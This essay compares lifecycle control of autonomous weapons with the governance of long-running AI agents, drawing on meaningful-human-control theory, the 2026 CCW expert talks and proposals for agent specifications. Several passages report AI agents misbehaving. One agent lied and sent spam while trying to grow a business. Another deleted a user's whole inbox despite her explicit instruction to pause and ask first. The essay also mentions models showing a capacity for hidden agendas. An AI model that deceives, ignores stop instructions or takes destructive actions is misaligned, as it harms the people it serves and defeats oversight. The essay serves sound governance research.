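# Lifecycle Control of Weapons as a Model for Governing Long-Running AI Agents

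## Directing a machine that acts later and elsewhere

Lifecycle control is an approach to governing autonomous weapons that spreads human control over a weapon's whole existence, from design and testing through authorization and use to the review that follows. Most of that control comes before launch because an autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention in those tasks. Civilian software now poses a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, and some agents work for days without anyone looking at the individual steps. Whether the weapons model suits them is an open question, and two invented cases help to clarify it.

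### Two authorizations

In the first case, a commander releases a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It has two hours to search 20 square kilometres for air-defence radars. Before the launch, she knew roughly where the enemy kept its radars, what signals they emit, and what the last surveillance flight had shown of the nearby villages. She chose a type of target, an area and a period, and judged that destroying radars there was worth the danger to people nearby. The munition's sensors and software, not the commander, determine which radar it hits, and when and where.

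In the second case, a hospital's head of purchasing starts an AI agent on a 30-day run. The agent looks for suppliers of gloves, catheters and infusion sets, negotiates with them by email and places orders. At the start, he knows the stock levels, last year's prices, the budget and the hospital's rules on approved products. He sets what kinds of goods the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the run ends. The agent decides everything else, including which firms to approach, what to offer them, when to stop negotiating and what to tell a salesperson who asks how urgently the hospital needs catheters.

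A case similar to the hospital's has already happened, on a smaller scale and with far less preparation. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs describes giving an agent a live iPhone app with 61 users, $350, an email account and full use of a Mac, and telling it to "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Over 24 hours the agent made 1,129 tool calls (single uses of a program or service). It brought in no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs reports that it lied and sent spam. The instruction left the agent to decide nearly everything, including how to treat the strangers it wrote to. The head of purchasing has decided much more himself, though he too will see few of the agent's emails before they go out.

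### Control before the run and control during it

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. In the second case, the principal is the hospital, acting through its head of purchasing. The term comes from economics, where the principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates a task to a person with different motives, who may then withhold information or put their own interests first. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) doubt that most present-day AI agents have hidden agendas, although they note that models have shown the capacity for them in controlled experiments. They give more weight to the risk that the principal states the objective badly or the agent exploits a loophole in it.

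A principal can direct an agent before it acts or while it is acting. Front-loaded control, the part of lifecycle control that people exercise beforehand, consists of a specification (a statement of what the system should achieve and which considerations it must respect), bounds (enforced limits on what it can do) and activation (the human decision to start a particular run). Runtime oversight means that people monitor, approve, correct or stop what the system does while it is acting. The commander relies almost wholly on front-loaded control, whereas the head of purchasing could approve every order.

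*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervising an agent during its run presents a dilemma. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. If she approves each reply, she is back to doing her own email, only more slowly. If she reads an occasional summary of the agent's conduct, she keeps the benefit of delegating, but she learns of a breach of confidentiality after it has happened, and some harms become visible only as a pattern across many harmless-looking messages. The paper therefore recommends that the principal put more of her effort into the time before and after the run.

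They borrow a scheme from Sheridan, a theorist of how people supervise automated systems, to show where the effort goes. In this scheme, a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns. Planning and teaching belong to front-loaded control, while monitoring and intervening belong to runtime oversight. Learning happens during inspection, when people review what the system did and then correct the next specification and bounds.

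Instead of approving everything or only reading summaries, the head of purchasing could approve only large orders, or only orders from new suppliers. But somebody has to define "large" or "new" in advance and build the agent to stop at those orders. Baum and colleagues accept this, and for that reason they treat front-loaded control and runtime oversight as complements. The principal's advance instructions include the conditions for escalation, in which the system hands a decision back to a human. Selective runtime oversight therefore works only as well as the front-loaded control that triggers it, unless a human happens to be looking at the right moment.

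### Tracking and tracing

To judge whether control from a distance counts as control, diplomats and scholars who debate autonomous weapons mostly use the standard of "meaningful human control", which requires that human reasons and responsibility govern what an autonomous system does. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase, and many governments adopted it without agreeing on what it means. The most influential attempt to define it is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018).

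Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human present in the process is not enough for control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They turn instead to a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in need across the street but cannot make himself go out fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include machines, so each condition becomes a requirement on a system and the people around it.

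The first requirement is tracking. A system tracks a human reason if a change in the reason would change its behaviour. The idea adapts Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person knows that P only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A system under meaningful human control must respond in this way both to the relevant facts around it and to what those facts mean for the reasons of the humans behind it. How reliably it must do so depends on what it is used for.

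A good record does not show that a machine passes the test, because the test concerns what would happen in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error on new photographs. It was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

The munition has the same weakness. The commander wants to destroy radars that threaten aircraft, provided that few civilians are near. Suppose a crew parks its radar beside a clinic. The commander's reasons now count against the attack, but the munition detects the same signal and still dives at the radar. The purchasing agent can respond to many more kinds of reason, since it reads text. If it finds a note that a ward has patients with latex allergies, it may well change its glove order. But tracking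 requires that it would change the order, and the head of purchasing cannot infer that from a week of sensible orders.

The definition does not specify whose reasons should count, as long as they are human. They can come from designers or legislators as well as the person who starts the run, so an agent that refuses an order because procurement law forbids it can be under meaningful human control even though this frustrates its user. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because she is in control of it.

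The second requirement, tracing, is that at least one human involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver, for example, cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for it because of the earlier choice to drink. Responsibility for a late event can therefore rest on an early decision, as front-loaded control requires.

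One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they know enough, but no single person satisfies the condition. The same could happen at the hospital. Engineers at the agent's manufacturer might know that it tends to give in to a persistent seller, while the head of purchasing, who will be held responsible for the bills, does not.

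None of this requires the human to be close by. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argues that an operator must make a decision near the time of each attack. Roorda, who defends the use of NATO's targeting procedures, replies that careful planning can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not depend on being close in space or time. They disagree with him about whether present institutions can provide that control, because they doubt that commanders now understand such weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition. It seems right to focus the disagreement on what the person who gives the authorization has to know, rather than on whether advance control is possible.

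### Distance in time and distance in context

"The human decided in advance" can describe a decision made earlier (distance in time) or one made without foreseeing the circumstances in which the machine acts (distance in context). The two distances often grow together, since circumstances are more likely to change during a longer run, but each can also occur alone.

On day 29 at the hospital, glove stocks have fallen as forecast, and the agent reorders the same gloves from the same supplier at the price it agreed to on day 2. The head of purchasing made his decision four weeks ago and would make it again today, so the long gap does no harm.

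Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* a case in which the distance was in context alone. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, gave an agent built with the software OpenClaw access to her email. The agent had worked well for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, which the test had not covered, it began deleting everything, despite her explicit instruction to pause and ask for confirmation first. Yue was following events and ran to the computer to stop it, but she still lost the whole inbox.

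How long a machine runs is thus a poor guide to how far it has departed from what its principal had in mind. The purchasing agent runs 360 times as long as the munition. But a radar crew can drive to a clinic in ten minutes, so the munition may be further from its commander's picture of the area in its second hour than the agent is from the hospital's plans in its fourth week. An expiry date limits only how long a machine runs, so it would not have helped Yue.

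### How long agents now work unattended

The longest well-documented run of 2026 lasted eleven days. From 7 to 17 August, a team of Claude agents worked in parallel, "largely autonomously", on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Humans wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and afterwards only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The final proof contains 29,511 theorems. Everyday runs are shorter, and the available figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which indicates the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agents run. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without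 human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. They found that the share of individual users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) gives an OpenAI figure for actual running time, which counts hours of activity regardless of what they produce. In August OpenAI was also testing a mode in which Codex sets itself follow-up tasks and keeps working until someone puts it "to sleep", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent'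 AI Agent* (2026), which summarised a report in *Wired*.

Eleven days is more than a third of the hospital's 30, but the Fermat run had an advantage that few tasks given to agents have. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a program that accepts correct proofs and rejects faulty ones, so a one-line specification was enough and nobody had to trust the agents' judgement about whether they had succeeded. Tomašev and colleagues list this property, verifiability, among the features that should decide how much a principal delegates. Another is reversibility, since a draft is easier to withdraw than a financial trade or an email to an outsider. The purchasing agent's task is weak on both, because no program can certify that a negotiation went well and the agent can't undo an offer that the supplier has already read.

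People can also use agents for months without letting them act unreviewed for long. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a developer who starts an agent session five times a day on an unattended computer. The agent fixes faults and writes features in eight of his software projects, then submits its changes as proposals. He reviews each proposal before merging it, and the next session starts from the result. He has worked this way since the summer. Software makes this easy because a proposed change can wait. But a supplier's offer may lapse by Friday, and a munition over its search area has limited fuel. When time is limited, people must settle how much direction they can give in advance and how much they must give live.

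## How human control is spread over a weapon's life

A commander who releases a loitering munition makes only some of the human decisions that direct it. Ministers, engineers, lawyers, testers and instructors have already decided much of what it can do, and she can reverse very little of that. Supporters of lifecycle control count all of these decisions as human control. Whether they are right depends on what each person can know when deciding and what nobody can change afterwards.

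### From one trigger to many touchpoints

The idea developed in Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In August 2018 the British government submitted a paper on "human machine touchpoints", the moments in a weapon's development, as well as its use, when people shape what it does. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts listed such touchpoints in its report that year, from political direction before development to assessment after use. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which calls for "a responsible chain of human command and control". The group did not settle what type of human involvement this requires, or how much.

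*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison et al., 2020), written for the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), tries to answer that question. It combines three types of measures because the environment, not the user, triggers each strike. Controls on the weapon limit its targets, tasks, effects, and where and how long it operates, and include ways to deactivate it. Controls on the environment involve using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians away while it operates. Controls on human-machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene.

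Only supervision and intervention require someone to watch. People can set most of the limits, and choose or clear the area, before launch. So although Boulanin and colleagues insist on human control in every attack, much of what they recommend happens beforehand.

### Before the commander receives the weapon

Ministers and senior defence officials first decide whether to buy a weapon that chooses its own targets. They can know what threats the country expects, what the weapon costs and roughly what the technology can do, but not in which war, or near which villages, someone will use it. A later government can cancel the programme, but a commander who has to destroy radars next week has only the weapons that earlier ministers bought.

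During procurement, buyers also specify how humans and the machine will interact, according to SIPRI in an event notice on the website of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. A line in a contract may therefore determine whether a munition has a radio link through which anyone could call it off. The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them.

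Engineers decide how the munition recognises a radar. They choose a machine-learning method, collect and clean recordings of radar signals, and design the operator's screen. They know the sensors and data well but know very little about the battlefield where the weapon will be used. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of a three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies*, says that unrepresentative data can make a weapon misidentify targets systematically, and that a poor screen can overload operators or push them towards a particular choice.

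Design also determines which instructions a weapon can follow later. If the munition has a receiver for radar signals but no camera, it cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from one beside a clinic, whatever the commander orders. If it strikes the radar beside the clinic against the commander's reasons, the tracking failure began years before the launch, with whoever left out the camera.

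Lawyers review the weapon next, although Just Security argues that they should be involved from the start, because otherwise the engineers in effect decide whether the weapon can comply with the law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires an authorised attorney to review every intended purchase of a weapon for consistency with the law of war, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The policy does not prescribe a single procedure for the review.

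The reviewing lawyers can study the technical file and the intended use. They have no particular attack in front of them, so the most they can do about villages is attach a condition, such as using the munition only in thinly populated areas, and hope that the condition reaches the commander. Their approval can also go out of date. If engineers update the recognition software afterwards, the lawyers have approved a weapon that no longer exists, and a substantial change may call for a new review. Aurel Sari describes a harder version of this problem in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a military network, one device may find a target, another confirm it and yet another strike it, and circumstances may determine which device does what. Nobody can then say in advance exactly which combination makes up the weapon. (An AI agent that acquires new tools during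 a run would present its reviewers with much the same trouble.)

Testers find out how the munition performs under the conditions they think of. US policy requires systems robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure (Congressional Research Service, 2024). But no test programme can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. A radar crew may set up decoys that copy a radar's signal, or switch on an old radar model that is missing from the training data. Testers can run more trials next year, but a commander launching tomorrow can only guess how the munition will perform in conditions they have not tried.

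Instructors pass on what the engineers and testers know to the people who will use the weapon. Just Security reasonably argues that commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet, but that they must thoroughly understand the risks of the particular system. Good training can give a commander the understanding that tracing requires. She is unlikely to gain it during an operation, when she may not know what she is missing.

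### From the mission plan to the review

The commander and her staff are the first people in this sequence who know the actual battlefield. They decide whether to use the munition and within what limits. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires them to attack only military targets, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. From this, Boulanin and colleagues derive the standard that the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as the law requires. Limits of two hours and 20 square kilometres might meet that standard in a desert but not around a market town.

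The plan can also include instructions for when it no longer fits the situation. Under the US directive, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, an autonomous weapon must keep to the area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. For AI agents, this is called escalation. It works only if the engineers gave the weapon a way to detect that it has gone outside its constraints.

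At activation, the commander can check the plan against the latest information once more. If the last surveillance flight landed six hours ago, she can send another. She still can't know which radar the munition will hit. If the munition has no radio link, activation is the last human decision about the attack, and no one can judge whether to hit a radar whose crew drives it to the clinic ten minutes later.

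If the munition does have a link, an operator may learn of the clinic in time. According to Just Security, operators authorise adjustments to a weapon's course of action, monitor it, and terminate an engagement that risks breaking the law or exceeding the mission's limits. They know more about the current situation than anyone involved earlier, but they can change much less. They cannot retrain the software, add a camera or turn the munition into a different weapon, and they may not notice a problem or react quickly enough even to abort.

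Afterwards, the commander's superiors, lawyers or investigators try to establish what happened. Unlike anyone involved earlier, they can know the outcome, but they can't undo it. They can only correct the next plan, the training or the design, as people who inspect an AI agent's work do. How much they learn depends again on the engineers, because without a built-in recorder the reviewers have only the physical damage and the commander's memory of what she intended.

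The *International Law Studies* series divides the decisions leading up to a strike among developers, commanders and operators. It describes operators as essential but in some ways the group with the least control, which goes against the usual picture of them as the last safeguard. It adds that a commander's constraints can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Just Security therefore recommends that policymakers use the earlier stages to make up for the operator's limitations.

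This ranking seems right for the munition, because an operator with a few seconds and a blurred picture has less influence over the strike than the officer who drew the search area. But it depends on how fast the weapon acts and what the engineers let the operator do. The operator of a ship that patrols for a week might have a great deal of control. The ranking also measures influence over the weapon's behaviour in general, but in the one attack where the crew has parked beside the clinic, the operator may be the only person who knows it, and good decisions by everyone else will not replace that knowledge.

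### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the treaty's members asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the contents the following week, according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements characterise lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, require control and human judgement, list measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle, and cover responsibility and accountability.

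The characterisation covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch said, in another United Nations transcript, that this depends on what the system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. He also distinguished a particular group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have identified, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. The loitering munition is given a class, "air-defence radars", so the characterisation covers it. The commander makes a real decision in choosing that class, but the munition selects each radar.

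For such weapons the text requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Delegations disagreed over the word order. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel's delegate objected that readers might take this to mean ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons System* (2026). In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation, without continuous supervision. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to modify both nouns. Greece also preferred the older wording, but accepted the change because the draft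 stated that humans exercise the control.

The report then covers measures that give effect to control and judgement. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced deletions and other changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The drafts therefore indicate what the measures are about, but not exactly what states adopted.

The December 2025 draft lists the **chain of command** as its first measure. Armenia's delegate had welcomed the inclusion of a responsible human chain of command and control in the revised draft of 3 September. For the munition, this should mean that a particular officer is accountable for the launch and that her superiors are accountable for her.

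**Limits on the operation.** The drafts refer to types of target, area and duration. They contain no figures, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out in the United Nations transcript, so they don't rule out two hours or 20 square kilometres in themselves. The ICRC and several states also wanted to restore an earlier reference to the number of engagements. Limiting that number makes no difference for a munition that destroys itself on the first radar it hits, but it matters for a system that can strike 50 times. It would also matter for the hospital's purchasing agent, which could do more damage with 400 small orders than with a single large one.

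**Changes to the mission.** Human Rights Watch describes a draft measure under which only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters. If the munition finds no radar, it is not allowed to switch to looking for lorries. A few hours before adoption, Turkey said it understood the corresponding paragraph to mean that the weapon may still perform functions by itself, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. On this reading, the munition may choose its own route. Self-protection is more worrying, because a weapon might protect itself by attacking something.

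**Deactivation.** Human Rights Watch also supported a draft measure on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. This ability is less useful the faster the weapon acts. Singapore's delegate made this point when objecting to a broader proposal that people should "retain the capacity" to act on their judgement throughout an operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, and a human is unlikely to intervene meaningfully in that time.

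The measures on risk apply earlier in the weapon's life. In den Bosch said they rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The revised draft of 3 September had weakened the wording slightly. In another United Nations transcript, he explained that nobody can easily guarantee that someone understands a system, so the text would ensure that the system "can be understood". This is a weaker requirement than tracing, because a commander may still receive an understandable weapon that nobody has explained to her. Another paragraph covers legal reviews. Turkey, which like the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that each state conducts these reviews according to its own obligations.

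### What states still dispute

Turkey also stated that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC, a humanitarian organization, had likewise told the same session that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Canada's delegate similarly said that people could take the necessary actions before or during an attack.

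Nobody in these exchanges claimed that humans must always exercise control in real time. The delegations disagreed about whether the advance measures are obligatory and how strict they have to be. The ICRC called them a minimum baseline and said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options, and a state that wanted to keep its options open would probably read them that way.

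The ICRC went further on targets and wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as a radar that directs anti-aircraft missiles. Other objects become targets through their use, location or purpose. A civilian lorry full of ammunition may be a lawful target in the morning but not in the afternoon, after soldiers have unloaded it. An advance decision about radars is therefore safer than one about lorries, even if the commander takes equal care over both. On 28 August the ICRC (2026) had published a working paper on the elements it considers critical for a legally binding instrument. Turkey, by contrast, said the group's work should not serve as a step towards one.

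Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law. But at the meeting where In den Bosch presented the report, Russia's delegate said that states should decide on the specific forms and methods of control themselves, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. On this view, lifecycle control describes what responsible armies do, and outsiders can't use it to find that a particular army has done too little.

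In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. American officials argue that existing law does not require a fixed standard of control and that one could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The appropriate level varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. The defence department issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported this March. American commanders thus work under more detailed written rules than their government will accept from others, though the department can rewrite those rules itself.

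After the experts adopted their report, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the text as a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, even though it did not reflect all the progress the group had made. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed that the treaty's Review Conference open such negotiations in November. Instead, when the conference ended on 21 November, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The legal status of the future instrument remains unsettled.

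The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an accord in 2028 as well. Until they agree on one, existing humanitarian law and her own country's rules require the commander to limit what the munition may attack, where, and for how long.

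## Specification: stating in advance what the system is to do

Bounds fix the range of actions open to a system, and a specification guides its choices within that range. If the hospital's bank rejects any payment by the purchasing agent above €20,000, that limit is a bound, because it holds however the agent understands its instructions. If the head of purchasing instead writes "never spend more than €20,000 on one order", the limit is part of the specification. It then works only if the agent applies the sentence correctly and still retains it weeks later. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that an agent on a long run can keep its goal while losing its limits.

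The specification matters more when people supervise a run less closely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that as agents work with less input from users, control tends to shift from correcting them along the way to setting constraints beforehand or stopping them once something has gone wrong. Some developers already set controls in advance. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at a single large company. These developers watched their agents and checked the results, but they also configured an agent before giving it a task and worked out a plan with it before it began.

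### Target profiles and instructions

The munition's specification consists mainly of a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as a target. For an air-defence radar, these might be a frequency band, a pulse pattern and a minimum signal strength. Only a match with the profile counts, so a clinic next to the radar has no effect on whether the munition attacks. Because the profile is so crude, testers can play the munition thousands of recorded signals and count the errors, and the commander can find out fairly precisely what she is authorizing it to hit.

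The head of purchasing can't write a profile for "a reliable supplier", so he gives the agent the phrase and the agent has to interpret it. It might look at a supplier's late deliveries, its debts or a strike in the port it ships from. Because the agent interprets the phrase, it can respond to facts that nobody listed, such as the note about latex allergies, but it can also take "reliable" to mean "answers emails quickly". A target profile goes wrong when its author omits something or when a decoy matches it. An instruction can also omit something, but competent readers may disagree about what it means, and the principal may not learn which reading the agent chose until the goods arrive.

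### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call an agent's specification a normative agenda, a documented set of conditions under which the principal lets the agent act. It should contain four kinds of content. The principal states the purposes the agent should pursue and which comes first if two conflict. She sets authorization boundaries around the actions, tools, data and contacts the agent may use. She names considerations, such as values, duties of her role and rules of her institution, for the agent to weigh when narrower rules don't decide a case. She also sets triggers for escalation, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or a pattern that has built up over many actions.

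Authorization boundaries limit an agent only if something enforces them. Likewise, the agenda as a whole has no effect unless training has made the agent responsive to it, or software inside or outside the agent restricts what the agent does.

The agenda rests on a distinction between proximal and distal reasons, which Baum and colleagues take from the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. A proximal reason is narrow and close in time to an action, such as a driver's reason to brake now. A distal reason is broader and more remote, such as the driver's plan to get home safely even if it takes longer. A self-driving car might brake, merge and give way correctly but still defeat that plan, for example by taking a fast road that the driver avoids in fog. The car would meet the tracking condition for proximal reasons but not for distal ones. Baum and colleagues want the principal to write her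 distal reasons into the agenda before the run, because someone reviewing individual actions may never notice that the agent is ignoring those reasons.

### The secretary agent

The paper's main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, including requests for meetings. It declines when she is already busy, when it doesn't know the person or when the topic is marginal to her work, and she would accept any of these reasons. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled her calendar, so the agent turns them down.

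Suppose that in one week the agent declines 12 requests, nine of them from students. The leader would approve any one of the nine refusals on its own, because her calendar is full and the reply is polite, but together they mean that she has stopped supervising her students. Her commitment to mentoring is a distal reason, and she never put it in the agenda. The agent can also circulate a confidential, unpublished manuscript widely by forwarding it half a dozen times, even if each colleague who asked for it had a good reason to read it.

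Requiring her approval for each refusal would not have helped, since she would have approved them all. She has to give an instruction about the pattern of refusals. She could add a consideration that her own students take precedence over journalists, or an escalation trigger for when the agent has turned the same student away twice, both of which seem obvious in hindsight.

A human secretary would probably have needed neither. Employees learn what the boss cares about through training, from colleagues and in conversation, and the boss can ask whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues think a principal can't rely on any of this with an AI agent, and so has to write down what an employee would absorb. That may be slightly overstated, because language models have learned a great deal from human writing about what supervisors owe their students. But Baum and colleagues cite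 research in which models did well on neatly packaged ethical cases and struggled to pick out the morally relevant features in noisy material, which would include a full inbox.

### Inspecting and revising

The leader could hardly have foreseen the nine refusals, so Baum and colleagues ask her to write down as much of her agenda as she can, perhaps trying out drafts on a simulated agent first, and to improve it in a cycle of specification, runtime and inspection. They call this a spiral because each turn should leave her with a better agenda. Some turns are short, as when the agent flags a single action before taking it, and some take months, as when her job changes and she has to rethink the whole arrangement.

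The leader can learn from inspection about herself as well as about the agent. She learns that she held a commitment she had never written down. She also finds cases where the agent had to choose between considerations she hadn't ranked, and she may discover that she doesn't know how to rank them. The students also get a chance to object.

For the cycle to work, the technology has to meet three requirements. **Articulability** means that the principal can express reasons together with their exceptions. For example, the agent may decline unsolicited requests from the media unless the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. A flat list of rules loses the link between reasons and their exceptions. **Inspectability** means that the principal can compare the agent's record with the agenda across many actions, in the time she has. A million machine-readable justifications would fail this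 requirement, however good each one was. **Modifiability** means that she can correct one consideration at a time, and that her corrections reach the agent quickly and reliably without retraining the model.

Baum and colleagues judge that current agents don't meet these requirements in any demanding sense, and conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. For an agent that takes written instructions, articulability and modifiability seem easier to achieve, since the principal can write in an exception or change a sentence in a minute, though the agent may not behave differently as a result. Inspectability looks harder, because if the purchasing agent sends 2,000 emails in 30 days, somebody at the hospital has to find the time to look for patterns in them.

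### An agenda for the purchasing agent

A short agenda for the hospital's run might look like this:

- Purposes: keep at least three weeks' stock of gloves, catheters and infusion sets, and pay as little as possible. If these conflict, stock comes first.
- Authorization boundaries: buy only products on the approved list, sign nothing that runs for more than 90 days, and don't reveal stock levels to suppliers.
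- Considerations: tell suppliers the truth, prefer firms that have delivered on time, and avoid depending on a single firm.
- Escalation triggers: hand back any order above €20,000, any order from a new supplier, and any case in which stock falls below one week.

The specification settles many of the agent's decisions in advance. When a salesperson asks how urgently the hospital needs catheters, the agent may neither lie nor disclose this, so it declines to answer. When the cheapest supplier is often late, the agent pays more to buy from another.

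On day 17, a regular supplier writes that a factory fire has cut its deliveries. It has 3,000 catheters left and will sell them all for €14,000, the usual price. The only other customer asking for them is a small clinic across town that will run out in four days. The hospital has two and a half weeks of stock, less than the agenda requires. The product is on the approved list, the supplier is known, the price is below €20,000 and stock is above one week, so no trigger applies and the agent buys all 3,000.

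The head of purchasing might have bought half and telephoned the clinic, or he might have bought everything, since his job is to supply his own hospital. He gave no direction on how to treat other hospitals in a shortage, and he may not have had a view until the question arose. He can later add a line forbidding the system from buying up scarce goods that another hospital needs, but then he has to decide what counts as scarce and whether a cosmetic surgery practice counts as a hospital.

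### The incompleteness argument

The catheters illustrate a general argument, much of which comes from Baum and colleagues. It starts with the claim that nobody can list all the relevant considerations in advance, because there are a great many and the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Baum and colleagues take this second idea, known as holism about reasons, from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. A low price is normally a reason to buy gloves, but it is a reason for suspicion if the batch is about to expire. Listing "low price" therefore doesn't determine which way it counts in a given case, and each exception can have its own exceptions.

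The claim does not hold for every task. For example, one line was enough to specify the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Baum and colleagues treat holism as a working assumption, which they would give up if agendas in some field stopped changing after many revisions. Reordering gloves may well be such a field, though negotiating with strangers probably isn't.

The argument also depends on the claim that an agent on a long run will sooner or later face a consideration missing from the list. If each decision independently has a chance p of depending on an unlisted consideration, the chance that at least one of n decisions does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an agent that makes 50 decisions a day for 30 days, or 1,500 in total, that chance is 78% if p is one in 1,000 and 14% if p is one in 10,000. Nobody knows the true value of p for a purchasing agent, and its decisions aren't independent, since the tenth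 order of the same gloves raises few new questions. A varied run is therefore more likely to involve something new than a repetitive one of the same length.

Rereading the agenda before work starts may reveal few of its problems. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks with gaps, ambiguities and contradictions that mostly come to light during the work. On the database tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these problems when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it could read only the task description. This is only indirect evidence about people, because the designers hid the problems deliberately and the reader was a model, but the head of purchasing also has little more than the description on the first morning.

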